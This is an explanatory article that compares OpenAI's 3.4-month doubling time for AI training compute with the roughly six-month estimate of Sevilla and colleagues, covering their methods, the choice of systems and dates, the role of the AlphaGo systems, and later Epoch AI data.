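# How fast AI training compute grew: OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and the six-month estimate of Sevilla et al.

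## How the two studies measured training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown exponentially since about 2012, and two studies have estimated how fast. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, covered about eight times as many systems, dating back to 1952, and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. The research institute Epoch AI continues the work of Sevilla and colleagues.

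A doubling time of T months means compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. At OpenAI's 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues get a doubling time of 5.7 months when they start their data in 2012, as OpenAI did, and at that rate compute grows about 4.3-fold a year. Over five years, compute grows roughly 200,000-fold at the OpenAI rate and roughly 1,500-fold at the slower rate.

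Both studies count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP here is a count, though chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for a speed, operations per second. OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

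Both studies count the compute used in the final training run of one model. They exclude failed runs, trial runs in which researchers look for good settings, and the computing that a finished model does for its users. Sevilla and colleagues chose this limit because papers seldom report the rest. OpenAI counted compute per model, instead of per chip or per data centre, because that measure seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The boundary between trial and final runs is not always clear in practice. OpenAI's figure for Neural Architecture Search, an automated hunt for good network designs, is the total compute for training 12,800 candidate networks.

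To get from a list of systems to a doubling time, both teams fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b of the log-linear fit is the number of factors of ten that compute gains each year, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) / b, or about 3.6/b. OpenAI's 3.4 months corresponds to a slope of about 1.06 and Sevilla and colleagues' 5.7 months to about 0.63. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But a low point near the start or a high point near the end makes the line steeper, and the effect can be large when there are few points, so the choice of systems matters more than the precision of any one estimate.

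### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI's chart covers fifteen systems, from AlexNet, the image classifier that won a well-known recognition contest in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the programs of late 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves. The systems in between are other image classifiers, speech and translation systems, and programs that played Atari games and Dota. OpenAI picked results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

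The condition about heavy compute use kept six influential papers, listed in an appendix to the post, out of OpenAI's trend. One, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AlphaGo Zero, four months later, used nearly 20,000 times as much. But the condition was loose enough to admit DQN, the Atari player of December 2013, which is on the chart at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, some two hundred times less than AlexNet a year earlier. If the fit included DQN, that lowered the early end of the line and made the slope somewhat steeper.

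For most systems OpenAI counted operations directly. A network handles each training example in a forward pass, which computes an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's weights. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide to the methods that both studies used, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer has to calculate one set of gradients for the weights and another to hand back to the preceding layer. So the full cost of an example is three forward passes. Networks mostly do multiplications paired with additions, and each pair counts as two operations. That gives:

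compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per forward pass and went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Training compute calculated from these rounded inputs is 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

For a sizeable minority of systems the papers lacked the detail for such a count, and OpenAI worked from the hardware instead. The method multiplies the number of GPUs (the graphics chips that do most of the training) by their peak speed, by the training time, and by an assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. OpenAI usually took 33% for GPUs. AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

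2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33

This comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is within 10% of the direct count. OpenAI published both calculations for five systems, and the results differed by less than a factor of 1.5 in each case. Some of its other estimates are rougher. For Google's neural translation system, OpenAI knew only that the production model had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research model, in one pass instead of ten. That implied 10 to 100 times as much compute, so OpenAI multiplied the research model's compute by the geometric mean of those two figures.

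OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of two or three, and it checked most of its estimates with the people who had built the systems.

Errors in the compute estimates for individual systems do not explain the gap between the two studies. Alongside the 3.4-month doubling time, OpenAI reported that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. A factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, which over the 61 months from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 gives 3.4 months per doubling. If OpenAI had overestimated AlphaGo Zero's compute by a factor of three, growth would shrink to 100,000-fold, or 16.6 doublings, and the doubling time would rise only to 3.7 months. A doubling time of 5.7 months over the same period would mean growth of about 1,700-fold, so the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of around 180.

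OpenAI's post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 in the chart's caption. The AI forecasting project AI Impacts preserved this wording in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page it published a day after the post. OpenAI later changed both figures to 3.4. Since 3.43 rounds to 3.4, this looks like a rounding correction rather than a new estimate. OpenAI also revised its comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The original post used a doubling time of 18 months, which would have yielded 12-fold growth since 2012. The current version uses two years, which would have yielded 7-fold growth.

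So compute grew far faster than chips improved. OpenAI attributed most of the difference to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers being willing to pay for them. By its account, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs. Large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, each several times faster than before. After that, methods that spread the work over many more machines raised the limit on compute again, at least for some applications.

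In November 2019 Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum that extended the analysis back to 1959 by adding about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. They found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012, roughly matching Moore's law, and then the 3.4-month trend. The booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in the older data. Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude with these early systems. At a two-year doubling time, compute grows about 100-million-fold in 53 years, so a tenfold error at one end would barely change the estimated trend.

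### Sevilla and colleagues' 123 milestone systems

Sevilla and colleagues replaced the hand-picked list with a database and written rules for entry. A system had to have a learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. They searched literature reviews, earlier datasets, historical accounts and the most-cited papers of the main conferences, and selected 123 "milestone" systems.

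These rules leave plenty of room for judgement. Systems from 2020 on had not had time to gather citations, so Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged choosing among them subjectively. The important difference from OpenAI is that no rule required heavy use of compute, so an influential paper qualified even if its system took little compute to train.

Sevilla et al. used OpenAI's two methods to estimate training compute, and the results can match closely. For the original transformer, a worked example in Epoch AI's guide gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.081 petaflop/s-days, compared with OpenAI's 0.089. The guide recommends assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other networks. But according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, the team often assumed 10% and often had to guess the type of GPU from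 the year of publication. Even if that assumption was too low by a factor of three, it would distort the estimated growth rate only if the team had relied on it more in some years than in others.

Then came the sorting. For each system Sevilla and colleagues computed a Z-score:

Z = (log compute of the system − mean log compute of its contemporaries) / standard deviation of the contemporaries

Sevilla et al. removed systems that had used exceptionally little compute compared with their contemporaries, meaning those with a Z-score below −2. Contemporaries are systems published within a year and a half of each other in one part of the paper, and within two years in another. The team removed five systems according to the text and seven according to one of the charts, often from new areas such as poker or the card game Hanabi. OpenAI had also excluded low-compute systems, but much more strictly,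 keeping only those near the top.

At the upper end, systems from AlphaGo in late 2015 onwards with a Z-score of 0.76 or more form a group of "large-scale" models. The systems left after both cuts form the "regular-scale" group. Sevilla and colleagues say they first picked out the large models by eye on the chart and then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice. The threshold of 0.76 is not very demanding. About 22% of cases in a bell-shaped distribution lie above it, as do 19 of the 79 systems since 2016, or 24%, in one of the paper's tables. Lowering it to 0.54 enlarges the group to 32 systems and lengthens its doubling time only from a little over 10 months to 11.6 months, so the growth rate of the large models depends little on the exact threshold. But moving the threshold cannot show whether these models are a separate population or just the upper quarter of a single one,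 and Sevilla and colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction.

Unlike OpenAI, Sevilla et al. attached error ranges to their results, using a bootstrap. They drew a new sample from the dataset at random, so that some systems appeared twice and others not at all, and fitted the line again. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting slopes as the interval. In each round they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, because the two estimation methods had differed by about that much in the few papers where they tried both.

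| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 | none given | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues: all systems | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5× |
| All systems | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 | 4.4× |
| All systems | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3× |

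The slow growth in the early era agrees with OpenAI's addendum. For the modern era, the doubling time is almost the same whether the period starts in 2010 or 2012. Excluding the large-scale models changes it only slightly more, giving 5.6 months since 2010. A summary table elsewhere in the paper gives 5.7 months for a slightly smaller group of regular-scale models, with a much wider interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months. All of these intervals lie above OpenAI's 3.4 months.

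The figure for large-scale models is much less certain. It is based on 16 systems, its interval ranges from 1.6-fold to 2.9-fold growth a year, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that the apparent slowness might be noise.

The intervals also account only for sampling variation within the dataset and error in the compute estimates, not for the choice of which systems to include. The sample leans towards academic publications, English-language sources, and systems the compilers considered notable. Sevilla and colleagues argue that this last bias makes their doubling times too long, because notable recent systems tend to be large and large systems grew more slowly. Judging by their own tables, the effect is small. If they had missed obscure, low-compute systems evenly across the decades, adding them would lower the trend line without changing its slope.

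### The largest runs and the typical notable system

OpenAI made a claim about the largest training runs, so a list of compute-heavy systems is a sensible place to look. Only a handful of projects are that large, and adding a thousand smaller ones would not help measure their growth. But with fifteen points, one or two extraordinary projects at the end of the period can set the slope, and nobody can tell from the list alone whether they began a lasting trend. Sevilla and colleagues also warn that outliers dominate trends among record-setting models in their own data, and advise against reading too much into them. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's selection either, since "a lot of compute for their time" sets no numerical threshold.

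The six-month estimate is more robust than OpenAI's because it rests on a database of 123 systems, and others can check the entries, drop a group or shift the start date to see how the slope changes. But a line fitted to all notable systems follows the middle of the range, which can rise at a different pace from the top. The six-month figure therefore describes growth in the compute behind a typical notable system, not the largest runs. The paper's large-scale group, which comes closest to what OpenAI measured, has a doubling time of nearly ten months. Epoch AI has since switched to the frontier for its headline figure on training compute, which in *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks leading language models instead of notable systems in general.

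The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes the top of the field over six years, while the 5.7-month one describes its middle over ten. The choice of years matters a great deal, since the doubling time across all the systems Sevilla et al. studied was 3.7 months between AlexNet and AlphaZero.

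## Why the two estimates differ

The 3.7-month figure comes from an appendix in which Sevilla and colleagues examine their disagreement with OpenAI. They fitted a line to the 31 systems in their database from AlexNet to December 2017, the month of AlphaZero, another to the 62 systems from the next four years, and a third to all 93. They then repeated each fit separately for regular-scale and large-scale models. The table gives the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals and the number of systems (n).

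| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale (from September 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2), n = 31 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8), n = 24 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), n = 7 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1), n = 62 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0), n = 47 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6), n = 15 |
| Whole period | 5.7 (4.9–6.8), n = 93 | 5.7 (5.0–6.8), n = 72 | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), n = 19 |

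The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different dates. The dataset of Sevilla et al. has twice as many systems as OpenAI's and different rules for including them, but over OpenAI's dates it gives nearly the same doubling time. Matching the dates shrinks the gap between the estimates (3.4 and 5.7 months) from 2.3 months to 0.3. The other 2 months come from including four more years of systems in the fit.

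The appendix contains several errors. The text dates AlphaZero to December 2018, a year late, though the table has the right month. The table also starts the last large-scale fit in December 2017, but its label and slope both point to September 2015. The large-scale counts are inconsistent, because 7 and 15 add up to 22, not 19. The compute range for the seven early large-scale models, from 2 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP over 27 months, implies a doubling time of 1.3 months, not 3.0. The range does match the slope if the line is extended back to September 2012, so the range is probably wrong. For the all-systems fits, which matter most here, the ranges and the doubling times agree.

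### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a single trend slowed down. Compute doubled about every 3.7 months until the end of 2017 and about every 4.5 months after that, so OpenAI measured only the faster period, while the 5.7-month figure covers both. The second is that large-scale models split off from the rest in late 2015 and followed their own trend. On this account, regular-scale systems grew at almost the same pace before and after 2017, and OpenAI found faster growth because it fitted one trend line to a mixture of the two groups.

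Sevilla et al. favour the two-trend explanation, partly because it fits later events better. They cite Lyzhov's *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), which argued that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. This counts against a single unchanged trend, but the one-trend explanation already includes a slowdown. That slowdown, however, only lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which is far too little to explain why the largest runs barely grew for three years. The 8.7-month doubling time of the later large-scale models comes closer to explaining this.

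Their other reason is that a sharp break in funding produced the large models. The evidence for this is thin. They quote rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar (which played the video game StarCraft) in 2019, and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3 in 2020. But Lyzhov estimates that GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the eightfold fall in estimated cost within three years is probably due in large part to different assumptions about prices. OpenAI also believed in 2018 that the hardware used for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, which is hard to reconcile with $35 million for one of them.

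Sevilla and colleagues concede that, without inside knowledge, they cannot tell whether these projects belonged to a different category or continued a trend. In their summary, they list the division into three eras among the paper's more speculative contributions.

Sevilla and colleagues checked whether their growth estimates depend on the threshold that separates large-scale from regular-scale systems. Thirteen systems could reasonably go in either group, including the image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played Dota. When they lowered the Z-score threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, the growth of the large-scale group barely changed, and the doubling time for the regular-scale systems rose only from 6.0 to 6.7 months.

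Compute for the large models grew more slowly than for the rest at both thresholds, although the intervals for the two groups overlap in each case. Both tests start in 2016, however, so they cannot show whether mixing the groups produced OpenAI's figure. The fits over OpenAI's dates are a better guide, and in these, removing the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than half of the way to 5.7. Sevilla and colleagues' own results therefore do not support their claim that separating the large-scale models would by itself explain the difference between the studies.

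### The drop at the end of 2017

Both explanations also have an arithmetic problem that the paper does not discuss. Compute grew faster in each half of the period than over the whole, both for all systems and for regular-scale systems alone. If compute had doubled every 3.7 months for 63 months and then every 4.5 months for 50 months, it would have doubled 28 times, or once every 4.0 months, so a slowdown from 3.7 to 4.5 months cannot explain the 5.7-month doubling time for the whole period.

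The overall growth rate is lower than the rate in either period because the two trend lines do not meet. The 2012–2017 line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the 2018–2022 line starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower, so a single line through both sets of points has to be flatter than either. Removing the large-scale models shrinks this drop, but the regular-scale fits still fall about fivefold, from 10^20 to 2 × 10^19. If those two fits were joined end to end, they would give a doubling time of 4.4 months. So neither explanation fully accounts for the 5.7-month doubling time.

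The fitted trend drops twentyfold at the end of 2017, but AI developers are unlikely to have suddenly cut their compute that much. Part of the drop comes from the AlphaGo systems, which pull up the end of the earlier line. The mix of systems may also have changed. The database has about one system every two months before AlphaZero and more than one a month afterwards. If the extra systems included smaller projects, the fitted level would drop even if no one used less compute.

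Chance could explain much of the rest. Systems from the same year differed so widely in compute that publication date accounts for only 48% of the variation in the earlier period and 36% in the later one. The 95% interval for the earlier period's slope is 0.6 to 1.3 factors of ten a year. Tilting the trend line about its midpoint to the limits of that range would multiply the compute at its final date by about six or divide it by about ten.

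This also weakens the apparent match with OpenAI. The interval for 2012–2017, from 2.8 to 6.2 months, contains both 3.4 and 5.7, and so does the interval for the later years. The simplest explanation of the all-systems data is that compute for the typical notable system grew at roughly the same rate throughout, and splitting the data gave two noisy estimates that both happened to be fast.

Later data support that account. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update with more than three times as many compute estimates, estimates that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, doubling every 5.9 months. Allowing the trend line to bend or jump did not reliably improve the fit.

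Epoch AI replaced the Z-score threshold for identifying the largest models with a top-ten ranking by training compute at release, which it considers less sensitive to outliers. For these models, by contrast, a line with a bend or a break fit better than a straight line in every bootstrap sample, with growth slowing around 2018.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had reached a similar result with Epoch AI's data, using only models with at least a tenth of the previous record-holder's compute. A bent line fit the data better than a straight one, by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra complexity. A lead of 5 to 10 points counts as strong evidence. The large-scale models of Sevilla et al. fit the same pattern, with a doubling-time interval of 2.1 to 3.5 months up to AlphaZero and 5.4 to 14.6 months after it.

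Growth slowed among the most compute-heavy systems, but a trend line fitted to all notable systems barely shows it. OpenAI's choice of years mattered because its list consisted mainly of compute-heavy systems and ended while their compute was growing exceptionally fast.

### How much depends on AlphaGo

A few systems account for much of that burst. At least three of the seven large-scale models up to December 2017 were successive versions of AlphaGo. When Sevilla's team posted its comparison with OpenAI online, one reader objected that two of these versions did not belong to any trend. AlphaGo Master, in January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as the largest earlier system in the database. By the database's estimates, AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master that October and remained the largest model for almost four years. This put it above GPT-3, whereas Lyzhov had ranked GPT-3 higher.

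The reader pointed out that a system's position in the data affects the slope as much as its size does. These systems were near the end of the data in 2018, which made the line steeper, but by 2022 they were in the first half of the large-scale era and made its line flatter. One company's willingness to use far more compute than anyone else on a board game could therefore have contributed both to OpenAI's very fast estimate and to the slow 10-month doubling time of the large-scale models. Sevilla was sympathetic, and replied that including the two systems left the median slope unchanged but made the fit much noisier.

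Game-playing systems are a poor guide to the general trend in training compute. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted each field separately from 2009 to 2022, they found doubling times of 6.0 months for vision, 4.8 months for language and 4.5 months for games. The uncertainty interval for games was so wide that it included shrinking compute. Four of OpenAI's fifteen systems played games, including AlphaGo Zero, which used the most compute on the chart, and the Atari player DQN, which used far less than AlexNet.

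Epoch AI now excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred estimate of the trend since 2018. It argues that they "single-handedly warp the trend" and are not typical of modern machine learning, since most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Compute at the frontier has doubled about every 7 months since 2018 with the two systems included, and every 5.8 months without them. Excluding them makes the slowdown at the frontier smaller but does not eliminate it. A trend line with a bend still fits the data better than a straight one, by 21 points on the Bayesian information criterion, compared with 38 when the two systems are included.

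Sevilla and colleagues also fitted lines to record-setting models, meaning those trained with more compute than every earlier one. They found a doubling time of 7.2 months for 2009–2016. For 2016–2022, they found 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo systems and 7.5 months without them. Excluding those two raises the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because later models no longer need more compute than AlphaGo Zero to qualify.

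These figures are unreliable. For the version that includes the AlphaGo pair, the text gives a doubling time of a year but the table gives 8.5 months, and the upper end of the interval printed for the 7.5-month fit is below the median. The interval for 2009–2016 is wide because there are so few systems. It runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months, so it does not rule out 3.4. Sevilla and colleagues add that record-setting systems reflect expensive one-off efforts more than the general push towards larger runs.

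Even so, the central estimates of the doubling time before and after 2016 are similar, and both are about twice as long as OpenAI's. Compute jumped between the two periods, around September 2015, the reverse of the drop in the all-systems data. An upward jump between two periods of moderate growth makes a line fitted across both steeper than the trend within either.

OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the 3.4-month doubling time averages about three years of growth at a pace not far from Sevilla and colleagues' estimate with two years of much faster growth. AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days to train. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from December 2015, took 0.30 by OpenAI's direct count. That is 56-fold growth in 39 months, or a doubling time of 6.7 months. Over the next 22 months, from Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew roughly 6,000-fold, a doubling time of under two months.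 Both rates are rough because each is based on only two systems.

The estimate also depends on how many systems are counted as the largest. Training compute for Epoch AI's running top ten, restricted to models from 2010 to June 2020, grew 6.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 5.9 to 8.0. That is a doubling time of 4.3 months, shorter than for notable systems in general but longer than OpenAI's figure. The period includes two years after the slowdown, so this result does not directly test the 2012–2017 estimate, but it shows that looking at the largest models does not necessarily give a doubling time of 3.4 months.

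### The translation system

Like AlphaGo Zero, Google's neural translation system is a point from those last two years that depends on a judgement call. It dates from September 2016 and is the largest system for which OpenAI published a worked calculation. OpenAI knew that the research model had trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, which comes to about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. It then multiplied this by about 32 to allow for the larger production model, and got 79.

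The adjustment has a large effect on the growth rate between AlexNet and this system, which came out 48 months apart:

- With it, compute grew about 14,000-fold, a doubling time of 3.5 months.
- Without it, compute grew about 430-fold, a doubling time of 5.5 months.

So a single assumption about a single system moves this two-point estimate from roughly OpenAI's answer to roughly that of Sevilla et al.

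OpenAI had good grounds for some adjustment. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes Google's production datasets as several orders of magnitude larger than the public benchmark. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), which tested the production system, repeats a more specific figure of two to three orders of magnitude. But the compute also depends on OpenAI's assumption of a single pass through the data. OpenAI's range for the adjustment runs from a factor of 10, which would give a doubling time of 4.0 months, to a factor of 100, which would give 3.1 months.

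Getting a doubling time of 5.5 months requires replacing the production model on the chart with the research model. The research model is better documented, but OpenAI was looking for the largest runs, so the production model is in principle the right choice. The swap would also change OpenAI's fitted line much less than the two-point estimate, because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would still be at the top. But if those two are excluded as untypical, a 3.4-month doubling time depends much more on the translation system, whose place on the chart is based on an educated guess.

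## What training runs after 2018 showed

Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's chart to show that its trend had ended. The largest, GPT-3 from May 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. Over those 31 months, compute would have grown about 550-fold at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and about 43-fold at the 5.7-month doubling time of Sevilla et al. At the actual pace, it would take more than four years to double.

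Lyzhov counted less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Returning to OpenAI's trend line in early 2021 would have taken a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. If compute had instead doubled every 3.4 months starting from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of April 2021 would have been about 3,500 times the size of GPT-3. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, so at the same price per operation that run would have cost at least $17 billion.

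In the database of Sevilla and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero had the most training compute of any model until August 2021, 46 months after its release. A 5.7-month doubling time would have produced 270-fold growth over that period.

This is a harsh test of the six-month estimate, because AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than its contemporaries that growth measured from it was bound to look slow. Measured from AlexNet, a fairer starting point, a 3.4-month doubling time predicts about 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of May 2020, and a 5.7-month doubling time predicts about 3 × 10^22. That run, GPT-3, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, some 200 times less than the first figure and nine times more than the second, so the slower rate comes much closer.

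### Why the largest runs stopped growing

Sevilla and colleagues suggest four reasons why their large-scale models might have grown more slowly than the rest, and do not choose between them.

One possible cause of the slowdown is the chip shortage of 2020–22. People working from home bought more electronics while bad weather and trade disputes disrupted supply. Graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply its best training chips. But the largest training runs had barely grown for more than two years before the shortage began, so it can explain only the later part of the slowdown.

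Engineering difficulty fits the dates better. Very large models don't fit in a single chip's memory, so developers have to split them into groups of layers and train these in parallel, which often takes a dedicated team. Mistakes are also hard to undo. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of them in, and by the time the team noticed, retraining would have cost too much.

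Budgets may also have been a limit. Sevilla et al. cite an estimate that Google's T5 language project, by no means the largest of its time, cost $10 million in cloud computing. OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. If Lyzhov's estimate of GPT-3's cost is right, those credits would have paid for 40 to 100 training runs the size of GPT-3. But the single run that Lyzhov thought OpenAI's trend required by 2021 would have used at least 40% of the credits and could have cost three times their value.

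The last suggestion is that companies trained larger models but did not disclose them. If so, the slowdown was smaller than published models indicate, but public data cannot show whether this happened.

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI tentatively offers another explanation. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the compute developers could have used. Once developers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could expand quickly by adding GPUs to small clusters. Going much beyond 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer. This would explain both the fast growth before 2018 and the slowdown after it, and it fits OpenAI's account of researchers moving from a handful of GPUs to hundreds.

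Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, a doubling time of 3.7 months, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Language models started out using far less compute than the largest systems of other kinds and caught up around the time of GPT-3. After that, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year. Training compute in a field can apparently double every three or four months while the field is catching up with the available hardware, but not for long afterwards.

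### Growth since GPT-3

Compute for the largest runs began growing quickly again after GPT-3. In the same update, Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth as 4- to 5-fold a year, or a doubling time of 5.2 to 6 months. This range fit both notable models in general and the largest ones. Compute for the top models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly matched it, growing about 5-fold a year at each company, while compute for Meta's grew about 7-fold.

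Epoch AI checked this range by extrapolating from GPT-3 to two later models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table shows the same extrapolation with OpenAI's doubling time and two from Sevilla and colleagues, and adds Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings. All figures are in FLOP, and the projections start from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23.

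| Model | Epoch AI's estimate | Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI) | Every 5.7 months (all notable systems) | Every 9.9 months (large-scale models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |

The 5.7-month doubling time matches the later models' training compute well, even though Sevilla and colleagues published it a year before GPT-4 came out. The match is partly luck, since the estimates for all three models are rough and a different starting point would make it worse. OpenAI's doubling time gives a figure 15 times too high for GPT-4 and nearly 200 times too high for Grok 4.

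Extrapolating from the 9.9-month doubling time underestimates training compute by a factor of 6 for GPT-4 and about 20 for Grok 4. This is surprising because Sevilla et al. fitted that figure specifically to large-scale models, so it should have been their best estimate for runs like these. They had suspected that the slow growth in compute for large-scale models was noise. The later runs suggest that they were right, or at least that the causes were temporary.

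According to Epoch AI's dashboard, as updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate covers the five largest models at any time, and Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips, longer training and better hardware. The 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year includes the 4.3-fold growth implied by a 5.7-month doubling time but is far below the 11.5-fold growth that OpenAI found. For notable models in general, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year as of September 2025, or a doubling roughly every six months.

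Estimates over shorter periods are much less precise. Between February 2022 and May 2024, the training compute of notable models also grew about 4.4-fold a year, but the 90% interval is 1.5 to 11.8, which includes OpenAI's rate. The case against a 3.4-month doubling time therefore depends on the largest models and on longer periods.

### The effect of the start and end dates

Even with thirteen years of data, the choice of dates makes a large difference. The doubling times below come from simple arithmetic on pairs of runs, not from a fitted trend, and neither Epoch AI nor the two original studies published them as a series:

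- AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero (2012–2017): 3.4 months
- AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 (2017–2025): 7.9 months
- GPT-3 to Grok 4 (2020–2025): 5.8 months
- AlexNet to Grok 4 (2012–2025): 5.1 months

Training compute doubled about 30 times between AlexNet and Grok 4, or once every 5.1 months on average. Eighteen of those doublings came in the first five years and twelve in the nearly eight years that followed. Compute grew much faster than the average before AlphaGo Zero and much more slowly just after it.

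The second figure uses OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The database of Sevilla et al. lists AlphaGo Zero as using slightly more compute than GPT-3, which would lengthen the doubling time to nearly nine months. With either estimate, the rapid growth before 2018 did not continue. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used more than 10^31 FLOP, around 50,000 times as much as Grok 4.

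### How far to trust the recent figures

OpenAI could check most of its 2018 estimates with the people who had built the systems. Outsiders can rarely do that now, because the leading laboratories treat training compute as a trade secret. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which charts Epoch AI's data, separates figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI had to estimate. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that reported figures are rare and that the estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. Half of the models, including almost every leading model of the past year, have no estimate.

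An error of that size would change the doubling time more over a short period than over a long one. If Grok 4 used a thirtieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be 10.7 months instead of 5.8, while the doubling time since AlexNet would rise only from 5.1 months to 6.1. If Grok 4 used 30 times the estimate, the doubling time would be 4.0 months since GPT-3 and 4.4 months since AlexNet, both still longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months.

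Numerical precision is a bigger source of error in recent estimates of training compute than it was in the early ones. Chips can now do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Someone who knows exactly which chips a company used, and for how long, can still get the FLOP count wrong by a factor of two by guessing the wrong precision.

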